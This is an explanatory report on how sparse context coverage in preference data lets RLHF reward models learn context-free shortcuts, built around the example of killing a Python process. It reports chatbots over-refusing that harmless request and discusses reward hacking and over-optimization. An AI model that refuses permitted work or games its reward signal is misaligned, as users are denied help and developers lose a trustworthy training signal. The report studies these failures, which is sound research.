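# How sparse coverage of contexts lets reward models generalize through context-free shortcuts

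## Reward models, preference data and the argument in outline

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score should predict which responses people (or an AI judge) would prefer. Developers use reward models late in the training of a language model, after it has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. By then the language model can produce far more answers, good and bad, than people could grade by hand. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

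Each judgment is made in one context. Context means everything besides the response that affects whether the response is good: the request, earlier turns of the conversation, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user, the purpose and the setting. A response can be right in one context and wrong in another, and any set of judgments covers only some contexts. A reward model may therefore learn a rule that fits the judgments but ignores context, such as "prefer the longer answer" or "penalize this word". Further training would then build that rule into the language model.

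### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the pairs in each ranking. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The reward model was itself a language model, but the team had removed its final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single number. Third, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

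Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. A user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the label records that choice but not the reason for it.

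To get from choices to scores, reward models borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is the strength of *i* divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, the formula becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

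Here *x* is the prompt, and *y1* and *y2* are the responses. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. A gap of zero predicts an even split between the responses, and a large positive gap predicts that nearly everyone will choose the first. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

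loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.5 and the vague answer 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the vague answer, the loss would have been 1.31. Training on the pair as labelled widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 3, the predicted probability is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05, so further training on this pair changes the reward model little.

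Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures. The loss determines only the gaps between scores, so their general level can differ from one prompt to the next. As *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts. A prompt that raises or lowers the scores of all its responses equally leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so context can affect a predicted preference only by changing the gap.

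The formula was easier to apply in its original setting. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares reward modelling with public arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average, which is ample evidence for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared once, with one other response, so there are about half as many comparisons as responses to score. The reward model must also score new responses that nobody has compared with anything. It can do this only by computing the score from features of the text, and it has to learn from the comparisons which features count.

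The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Separately, they trained reward models on data from some groups of labellers and held one group out. These models predicted the choices of the labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%.

### From scores to behaviour

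The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not get the probabilities right as long as it ranks responses correctly. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the winning responses, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt for this method.

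Reinforcement learning works on the language model directly. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(current model, reference model).

The reference model is the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues included this penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Reward hacking, a related term, means earning a high score without doing what the reward should encourage.

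Developers can teach a language model to refuse harmful requests with preference pairs or with example answers. In a preference pair, one response to a harmful request complies and the other declines, and the label favours the one that declines. The reward model learns to score the refusal higher, and reinforcement learning then makes such refusals more frequent. With example answers, someone writes a suitable refusal and the developers fine-tune the language model to reproduce it, without using a reward model.

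The right answer to a risky request depends on the developer's policy. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, even for potentially harmful requests, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI later moved away from training a yes-or-no refusal decision. Its system card for GPT-5 describes "safe-completions", which judges the safety of the output instead of classifying the user's intent, and rewards as much help as the safety policy allows. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to refuse more broadly when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, which makes the user part of the context that determines the right answer.

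By 2026, a learned scorer was one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: human feedback, rewards that a program can check, and rubrics, written lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each response.

Learned reward models are still used. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its reward from the publicly available Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracts a penalty that grows with response length. People also still supply preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives crowd workers.

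Other developers have replaced the scorer. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For everything else, the language model itself replaces the conventional reward model and judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. This training still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines two kinds of reward to train a model that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent. An AI judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and a program checks some of the predictions directly. The two rewards are weighted nine to one, and the program's checks are meant to limit reward hacking.

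Rubrics do not remove the underlying difficulty, since a list of criteria is still a stand-in for quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without one preferred the model before training. This happened even when a stronger verifier applied the rubric. But the argument about thin coverage concerns rules that a model infers from labelled pairs, so it applies most directly to learned scorers, less directly to an AI judge that works from written criteria, and hardly at all to a test suite.

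### Killing a process and killing a person

The example used throughout this report is a user who asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" The user wants to force a running program, written in the Python programming language, to stop. "Kill" is the ordinary technical word for this, and the Linux command that does it is called *kill*. Suppose another user asks for help killing a person. The two prompts share their most conspicuous word, but the first calls for instructions and the second for a refusal. If the choice is between helping and declining, the better response to one prompt is the worse response to the other. This switch is called a preference reversal.

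The example comes from real exchanges in 2023. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, records one in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server. The model apologized and said it "should not provide recommendations about harming processes or systems". In another exchange, a chatbot declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being", but a few sentences later listed *kill* among the tools the user might try. These are over-refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request that superficially resembles a harmful one.

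A reward model could produce this error through a shortcut, a rule that predicts the training labels but is not the standard the model should learn from them. The rule might lower the score of any response that contains the word "kill", whatever the prompt. This would be a context-free shortcut, because it depends only on the response. A trigger-word shortcut might instead favour a refusal whenever "kill" appears in the prompt, regardless of the words around it.

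It is unclear from the transcripts whether any reward model contained such a rule. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, because system prompts and the developer's guidelines for the training data also shape what a chatbot says. Many services also run separate safety filters. The behaviour has become less common since 2023. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal in the areas it tested. The example is still useful because the right answers are obvious and the misleading feature is a single word.

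### The argument in five premises

The argument leads from the data to the behaviour of the finished language model.

1. The data cover most contexts thinly. Coverage is the extent to which the data show each relevant feature of responses in each relevant kind of context. In the example, the data would hold many pairs in which "kill" refers to violence and few or none in which it refers to software.
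2. A rule that ignores context fits those data nearly as well as the intended one. A penalty on "kill" would agree with almost every label on the pairs where the word occurs.
3. Training favours the simpler rule. Of two rules that fit about equally well, the reward model ends up with the one that leaves context out.
4. The rule then carries over to contexts the data did not cover. The reward model applies the penalty to the Python question and scores the refusal above the correct command.
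5. Optimizing against the reward model turns the error into behaviour. The language model comes to refuse the Python question because refusing earned the higher score.

Each premise can fail separately. The data might include plenty of questions about stopping programs. They might be sparse overall but contain enough preference reversals for a context-free rule to fit them badly. Both rules might fit, and training might still produce the contextual one, since a reward model usually starts from a language model that has been trained on many examples of both senses of "kill". A reward model might learn the penalty but apply it only to prompts similar to those that produced it. It might also score the Python question wrongly without visible effect, if the KL penalty keeps the language model close to an initial model that already answers the question well.

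The first four premises concern the reward model, and only the fifth concerns the language model that people use. Observing a chatbot is therefore a weak test of the whole argument. A chatbot can answer the Python question correctly even if its reward model is faulty, and it can over-refuse because of example answers or a safety filter, with no reward model involved.

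## What it means for data to cover a context, and how thinly they do

The argument's first premise is that preference data cover most contexts thinly. This premise needs a definition of coverage that lets a judgment on one text count as evidence about another. If data covered only the exact prompts they contain, the premise would be true but not very informative, because almost every prompt a chatbot receives differs from every prompt in its reward model's training data, and reward models still predict many preferences correctly.

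### Covering texts and covering features

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) borrows such a definition from causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what would have happened under a different treatment. Here the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the label. A patient who takes a drug gives no direct evidence of how she would have fared without it. Likewise, a labeller who compares two answers leaves no record of how she would have judged two others. The reward model has to predict those missing labels.

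Three conditions together make this possible from the observed labels alone. Under consistency, the recorded label is the labeller's real preference between the texts she saw. Under unconfoundedness, nothing outside the record influences both which texts she sees and how she judges them. Under positivity, every combination of texts has some chance of appearing:

0 < P(x, y1, y2) < 1 for every prompt x and all responses y1 and y2.

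If all three hold, the share of labellers who chose *y1* over *y2* estimates the true probability of that choice, and applying the inverse sigmoid to that probability gives the difference in reward between *y1* and *y2*.

Positivity in this literal form is hopeless for text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible remainder is still far beyond any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move the condition from texts to latent features, the underlying properties that determine how good a response is. Prompt features include the topic and the type of task. Response features include length and style, and also properties that depend on the prompt, such as whether the answer is correct. The reward must depend on the texts only through these features, and every combination of features must be possible:

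0 < P(a, b1, b2) < 1 for all prompt features a and all response features b1 and b2.

When latent positivity holds, a reward model can predict a preference between two texts that nobody has judged by using judgments on other texts with the same features. For example, a labelled pair about stopping a Ruby program is evidence about stopping a Python program, as long as the choice of language doesn't affect which answer is better.

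Latent positivity is a much weaker condition than literal positivity, but ordinary data can still violate it. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, work-related prompts mostly draw formal answers, so the data contain few informal answers to work-related prompts and few formal answers to casual ones.

We can count coverage once we choose the context features that matter and one response feature, such as whether the answer contains the word "kill". A cell is one combination of values for all of these features, so each context has two cells, one for responses with the response feature and one for responses without it. The coverage of a context is the number of pairs with one response in each of its cells. Only these pairs give evidence about the response feature, because training depends only on the reward gap between the two responses. If either cell is empty, coverage is zero.

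### Counting the cells

A set of *k* yes-or-no context features defines 2^k contexts, and adding one yes-or-no response feature doubles this to 2^(k+1) cells. For requests that mention killing, the context features might include whether the target is alive, whether the text is fiction, whether the user has a professional reason to ask, and whether the system prompt allows the subject. These four features give 16 contexts, or 32 cells with the response feature.

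For comparison, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has 63,967 prompts from six sources, with four responses to each (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *AIR*). Each prompt belongs to one context, so the dataset can't cover more contexts than it has prompts.

| Context features (k) | Contexts | Cells | Largest share of contexts that 63,967 prompts could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 100% |
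| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 100% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 98% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 6% |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 2.1 billion | 0.006% |

These shares are upper limits because they assume that prompts are spread over as many contexts as possible, whereas real prompts cluster heavily. If each feature is present in one prompt in ten, independently of the others, then about 640 of the 63,967 prompts have any two given features, about 64 have any three, and about 6 have any four. The expected number with any five is below one.

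But the count can also exaggerate the problem. The data need to fill every cell only if the context features act jointly on the value of the response feature. If each context feature acts separately, the data only need to show the response feature present and absent, both with and without each context feature. That takes 4*k* cells, or 80 for twenty features, which a large dataset could easily fill. For "kill", a single feature (whether the target is alive) may settle most cases. A large number of empty cells therefore does not show that coverage is sparse in a way that matters. The harmful gaps are in contexts where the preference reverses.

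### Cells that are nearly empty

Even a cell with some data in it can cause trouble, as one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments shows. UltraFeedback includes scores for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers defined a reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of responses. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the pair's difference in truthfulness and its difference in instruction-following. The reward model was not given the two scores. It was a small network that took as input embeddings from the language model Llama-3-8B, which are lists of numbers that the language model computes to represent a text.

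On new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. The researchers also tested on pairs in which the two qualities conflicted, so that the more truthful response followed instructions less well. On these pairs, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole.

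The reason is that only conflicting pairs reveal how much each quality counts. When both qualities favour the same response, any positive weights predict the label. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 50% at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. No combination was entirely missing, so unlimited data would have solved the problem, but 15,000 pairs did not. An ordinary test on held-out pairs would also have missed most of the damage. The experiment concerns two qualities of the response, though, so it measures the cost of a rare combination in general and not of a rare context in particular.

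### What real preference sets contain

Developers of the leading models publish little about their current preference data, so the available counts come mostly from open datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 160,000 comparisons, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect alignment data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) uses a set of 148,211 pairs. One part of it contains 24,806 pairs on 14,662 prompts, or about 1.7 per prompt, and roughly one in seven of those prompts also occurs elsewhere in the set. Repeated judgments are even rarer in the public chatbot arena. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes between them and found that, in over 99.9% of cases, a pair had only one such vote on a given prompt.

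Having few comparisons per prompt can be reasonable, because spreading a fixed number of labels over more prompts covers more contexts. But each prompt then has only one noisy judgment, so the reward model must combine judgments from many prompts to learn anything reliable. How well this works depends on how many prompts of each kind the data contains.

Topic is the easiest aspect of context to count. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorts the arena's release of about 140,000 human preferences into topics by clustering short descriptions of the prompts. With 400 or more clusters, the topics become noticeably more specific, but the smaller samples make comparisons between chatbots less clear. An even split into 400 topics would leave about 350 votes per topic, before any division by user, purpose or setting.

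The mix of topics also depends on how a dataset was collected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, keeping only the 41,787 examples in which the user made a claim. Factual matters dominated the HH-RLHF examples, while Community Alignment had relatively more about morality, relationships and how people see themselves. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF alone would therefore be trained on fewer replies to users who are wrong about themselves than to users who are wrong about a fact, such as a date.

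Some developers set out to widen coverage. *TaP* (2025) generated prompts from a list of 724 subjects based on China's catalogue of undergraduate programmes. One language model wrote 27,715 prompts and another wrote 50,929, or about 38 and 70 per subject. This adds topics that users seldom raise, but the list controls only the topic, so developers must vary who is asking and why in some other way.

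Expert-made sets are smaller and can be lopsided in a different way. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English set that seven scholars built over about a year to express an Islamic ethical framework. It contains 5,386 preference pairs on 2,243 prompts. Of these prompts, 95.8% have exactly one accepted response, and most have two or three rejected ones. The scholars deliberately concentrated the set on failures by keeping a prompt only if at least one language model had answered it unacceptably. In a companion set of 2,546 prompts, 42.1% concern theology and 3.1% concern economics.

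A single accepted response shows one good answer but little about how much good answers can vary. Experts wrote the accepted response in 91% of the pairs, and language models wrote all the rejected responses, so any trait that separates expert prose from model prose predicts most of the labels, whatever the question. A reward model could also learn that trait as a context-free shortcut. Sencar and colleagues did not test for this, and in their training runs they mixed the set into a much larger one of about 195,000 pairs.

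### Harmless requests with alarming words

Developers often organize safety data by type of harm. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts safety-related prompts into illicit, erotic, hateful and sensitive. More than half are illicit, and 9.81% are sensitive. Such a list helps collectors find many ways a request can be dangerous. The question about killing a Python process fits none of these categories, so a dataset built category by category will include it only if someone deliberately adds harmless look-alikes.

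There seems to be no published count of how often such look-alikes occur in ordinary safety data. The known figures come from datasets whose makers chose the proportion. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), which studies a way of changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, uses 1,844 harmful prompts and 1,000 that seem toxic but are safe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) deliberately fills cells by building harmless prompts of eighteen types, including homonyms, dangerous verbs with harmless targets, and sensitive terms in legitimate professional settings. However, it discards any prompt for which the model being trained has not produced a verified helpful answer, which may remove some of the requests that would be most useful for training it.

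Which contexts the data cover can matter more than how many examples there are. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues that lead a model to refuse from harmful training prompts, and wrote 248 harmless examples containing the same cues. Fine-tuning with these reduced over-refusal more than using about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Thousands of recipes and travel plans provide no evidence about harmless uses of "kill". The experiment fine-tuned language models directly, with no reward model, but coverage probably matters in the same way for reward model training data.

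A related gap appears in the training data of guard models, which are classifiers that screen chatbot traffic for harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined responses to harmful prompts in two such datasets. WildGuardMix has no refusals that are also harmful, and the other dataset has 114 among nearly 20,000 refusals. Such a response is easy to produce by putting "I cannot fulfill your request" in front of harmful instructions. Refusal phrases like this caused all seven guard models in the reported results to pass some harmful responses as harmless. These are the errors one would expect from the gap in the data, although the results do not prove that the gap caused them.

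### When people judge the prompts they wrote

The arena's users, and the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF, wrote their own prompts and then judged the answers. This threatens unconfoundedness, because the same trait can shape both what a person asks and which answer they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population of medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask more about niche topics, and those questions draw answers full of jargon. Experts also like such answers more than laypeople do. In the resulting data, jargon wins on niche medical questions, but it is unclear whether this is due to the topic or to the experts asking about it. A patient who asks the same question may therefore get an answer suited to an expert.

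HH-RLHF has this problem in an extreme form. In one half, labellers asked for help and judged only how helpful the answers were. In the other half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and judged only how harmless the answers were. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the resulting data to vary the overlap, building six training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the type of prompt matched the standard of judgment rose from 50% in the first set to 100% in the last, the same share as in the original data. The reward models received the standard as an input.

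| Share of training pairs that match | Plain model, matched test pairs | Plain model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model had an extra training objective that discouraged it from keeping information about the type of prompt. This helped when at least a tenth of the pairs were mismatched. When none were, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the plain model, and neither was far above chance. A better design could help a model use a small amount of overlap, but it could not make up for having none.

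Removing the link would mean assigning prompts to labellers at random, but experts are valuable partly because they know what to ask. In the dataset that Sencar and colleagues describe, the three teams wrote their own prompts, and on average 79.6% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours in meaning came from the same team, compared with 39.4% under random mixing. In the companion set of example answers, one team took 47.3% of its responses verbatim from language models, while another took 0.2%. Topic, judge and style of answer therefore varied together, even though the teams shared a framework and reviewed each other's work.

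### Facts that nobody recorded

In the medical example, the user's expertise affects the label but appears nowhere in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a variable hidden context. With thin coverage, by contrast, the deciding fact is in the prompt, but too few pairs show its effect. If few prompts in the data mention a "Python process", collecting more of them will help. But if the deciding fact was in an earlier turn that the dataset omits, more pairs of the same kind will only estimate the same mixture more precisely, so the missing fact has to be recorded. Hidden context can do harm even when prompts are assigned at random, and it becomes a confounder when it also influences which prompts people write.

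A reward model trained on such data must merge judgments from different contexts into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that averaging over hidden context in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. This rule can rank an option first even when most people prefer another.

Suppose the only recorded prompt is "How do I kill it?", without the earlier conversation, and the candidate responses are a terminal command, a question asking what "it" is, and a refusal. In 60% of cases, the missing conversation was about a frozen program, and labellers prefer the command to the question and the question to the refusal. In the other 40%, the conversation was worrying, and labellers prefer the question to the refusal and the refusal to the command. The command beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its win rates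 add up to 1.2. The question beats the command 40% of the time and the refusal every time, which adds up to 1.4. The refusal's total is 0.4. If the data compare every pair of responses equally often, Bradley-Terry training gives the question the highest score, even though labellers prefer the command to it in 60% of cases.

Asking for clarification is sensible when the conversation is missing. It does harm when the chatbot can see the conversation but its reward model learned from data without it. The reward model then has no examples showing that the command is right in one conversation and wrong in another.

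### Whether features make up for missing texts

The best objection to the premise is that most cells are empty but this doesn't matter. The pretrained language model that a reward model starts from may already represent "a request to stop a program" in much the same way for Python, Ruby and a frozen browser. A few judgments on any of these might then cover them all.

Theory gives this objection some support. Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for each of *N* responses would take at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons, far more than preference sets contain. They then treat the reward as a smooth function of the text's embedding, and prove that the error of a suitable neural network shrinks as the number of pairs *n* grows. The main term in their bound is proportional to

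n^(−s/(s+d)),

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding and *s* depends on how regular the problem is. With *s* = 2 and *d* = 10, making this term ten times smaller takes a million times as many pairs, and real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A reward model may do much better than such a bound. But the theorem concerns average error over the kind of data that the model was trained on, so it promises nothing about a context that those data lack.

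Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that new prompts affected reward models' performance far less than responses from new language models did. They trained the reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts, with one pair of responses for each, then tested them on familiar and new prompts with responses from familiar and new language models. They measured performance with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, tau on responses from new language models was 0.592 for familiar prompts and 0.587 for new ones. On new prompts, tau fell from 0.705 with responses from familiar language models to 0.587 with responses from new ones. Three other reward models showed the same pattern.

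On this evidence, a reward model does not need to have seen a particular prompt, so the premise is wrong if taken literally. The evidence is weaker for contexts, for two reasons. First, Hong and colleagues drew the new prompts at random from the same collection, so the kinds of request that were rare in training were equally rare in the test. Second, the correct rankings came from another reward model, ArmoRM, and they did not examine how much ArmoRM itself depends on context.

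The result is also compatible with the problem the argument describes, because a reward model that ignored the prompt and scored only the response would lose no accuracy when the prompts changed, but would lose accuracy when the style of the responses did. Pretrained features are not a complete answer either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used embeddings from a pretrained model in both of their experiments and still found large losses on rare combinations. However, they kept the embeddings fixed, and a reward model that adjusts the whole language model during training might do better. Good performance on new prompts can come from features that carry over between contexts or from a rule that ignores context, and testing on a random split of the prompts cannot distinguish the two.

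## What makes a reward context-free

The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), called a value judgment basic to a person if no change in that person's factual beliefs could make them revise it, and non-basic otherwise. One of his examples of a non-basic judgment is that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. Someone who holds it may drop it on learning that the poor have become poorer and the rich much richer. A person who would never regard killing a human being as justified, whatever the facts, holds a basic judgment.

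Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, apply this distinction to preference data. They argue that many labels, perhaps most, record non-basic judgments, because more information about the context could reverse them. For example, the better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better etiquette advice on where the user lives.

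It is easier to show that a judgment is non-basic than that it is basic. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), the philosopher Hilary Putnam points to Sen's explanation that one circumstance in which a person would change their mind proves a judgment non-basic, but nobody can consider every conceivable circumstance. Similarly, a single prompt that reverses a preference between two responses proves that the preference depends on context, but a preference that stays the same across a thousand prompts could still depend on context.

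A reward model compares texts, so it may need the prompt even when the criterion for comparing them never changes. For example, "prefer the correct answer" may hold everywhere, but "Canberra" is the correct answer to only some questions.

"Basic" describes a judgment that the reward model should learn from the labels, and "context-free" describes a rule that the model has learned. A context-free rule is harmless when the intended judgment is basic, but it is a shortcut when that judgment is non-basic.

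### Terms that cancel

A reward model can take the prompt as input and still have context-free preferences. To see how, split the score into three parts:

r(x, y) = (a part that depends only on x) + (a part that depends only on y) + (a part that depends on both).

The part of the reward that depends only on *x* adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out of the reward gap. Context can therefore change the gap only through the part that depends on both *x* and the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that a reward model could omit prompt features if their effects were purely additive, but they argue that this is rarely the case.

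Their example is conciseness. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and either can be too short or too long. Let *z* be the conciseness of a response and *c* the ideal for the task. A simple version of their reward is

−(z − c)² = −z² + 2cz − c².

The term −c² depends only on the prompt, −z² only on the response, and 2cz on both. Suppose the ideal conciseness c is 3 for a summary and 1 for a story, and two responses have conciseness z of 3 and 1. The more concise response scores 4 points higher for the summary and 4 points lower for the story. The −c² term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in each comparison. The −z² term gives the less concise response an 8-point advantage for both prompts. The preference reverses because the 2cz term gives the more concise response a 12-point advantage for the summary but only a 4-point advantage for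 the story.

Prompt-only terms also cancel when developers use the scores. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, as does GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses and standardizes their rewards within that group. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that this standardization removes a shift shared by all the responses but not a preference among them. They found both effects in a Skywork reward model. It gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. This increase would cancel if it were equal for all responses, but it was larger for responses that the language model had written for those prompts, which changes the score differences between responses.

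A dangerous word in a prompt can therefore affect what the language model learns only by changing which response the reward model prefers, or how strongly. Suppose a reward model subtracts 5 from the score of every response whenever the prompt contains "kill". For the Python question, the correct command and the refusal would lose the same amount, so the language model would learn nothing from the penalty.

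### Separating the prompt-free part

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, propose a way to measure how much of a reward gap comes from the responses alone. They write

r(x, y) = r1(x, y) + r2(y),

where *r2* is the prompt-free reward and *r1* is the prompt-related reward. Any prompt-only term belongs to *r1*. The equation does not determine the split, since one could add any function of the response to *r2* and subtract it from *r1*. Mao and colleagues therefore add a condition. For each pair of responses, the prompt-free gap d = r2(y1) − r2(y2) must satisfy

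average over x of sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − d) = 1/2.

Subtracting *d* makes the average preference over prompts one half, so what remains favours neither response when the prompt is unknown. The average covers the prompts that might have produced this pair, weighted by their probability. Raising *d* always lowers the average, so only one value satisfies the condition, and a simple search finds it. Mao and colleagues derive the condition from information theory by requiring that the preference due to *r1* carry no information about the overall prompt-free preference, but otherwise as much information as possible.

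Suppose a user asks "How do I kill it?", and this time the reward model's input includes the earlier conversation, which was about either a frozen program or a neighbour's dog. The two responses are a terminal command and a refusal, and a positive gap means the reward model scores the command higher. Because the two conversations are equally common, *d* is the midpoint of their gaps.

| Reward model | Gap, frozen program | Gap, neighbour's dog | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gaps |
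|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 and −3 |
| B | +1 | −5 | −2 | +3 and −3 |
| C | −1 | −5 | −3 | +2 and −2 |
| D | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 and 0 |

For reward model B, sigmoid(3) is 0.95 and sigmoid(−3) is 0.05, which average to one half. B leans towards refusing but still ranks the responses correctly in both conversations. C's scores also depend on the conversation, but its lean towards refusing outweighs that effect, so it scores the refusal higher even for the frozen program. D makes the same error, but it is entirely context-free.

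Averaging the raw scores over prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme values can dominate the result. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first response scores a million and the second scores zero on 0.1% of prompts, while on the rest the first scores zero and the second scores one. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, so the first response looks far better although it loses on 99.9% of prompts. The one-half condition averages probabilities instead, so no single prompt can contribute more than 1, and the prompt-free gap is about −1, in favour of the second response.

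### Limits of the split

The prompt-free gap depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the reward model. If 90% of the conversations were about frozen programs, B's prompt-free gap would be +0.78 instead of −2. The same reward model would then appear to favor the command.

If only one prompt could have produced a pair, the condition assigns the whole gap to the prompt-free part. Mao and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic estimate, because without a second prompt there is no evidence that the preference depends on context. Sparse coverage can therefore make a preference look context-free even when the reward model would change it in another context.

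Mao and colleagues name the additive form as their method's main limitation. A reward might instead multiply a response's length, relative to the average, by a quality factor of 1 for the better response and 0.1 for the worse. Suppose one response is half the average length and another is twice the average. If the prompt makes the short one better, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, a gap of +0.3 (short minus long). If it makes the long one better, the scores are 0.05 and 2, a gap of −1.95. With equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is the average of these, −0.825, although the two length factors differ by 1.5. In a simulation with this kind of reward, the method still gave mostly lower prompt-free gaps to pairs in which the preferred response was shorter. It detected the direction of the length bias but not its true size, so they do not use *r1* directly as a score.

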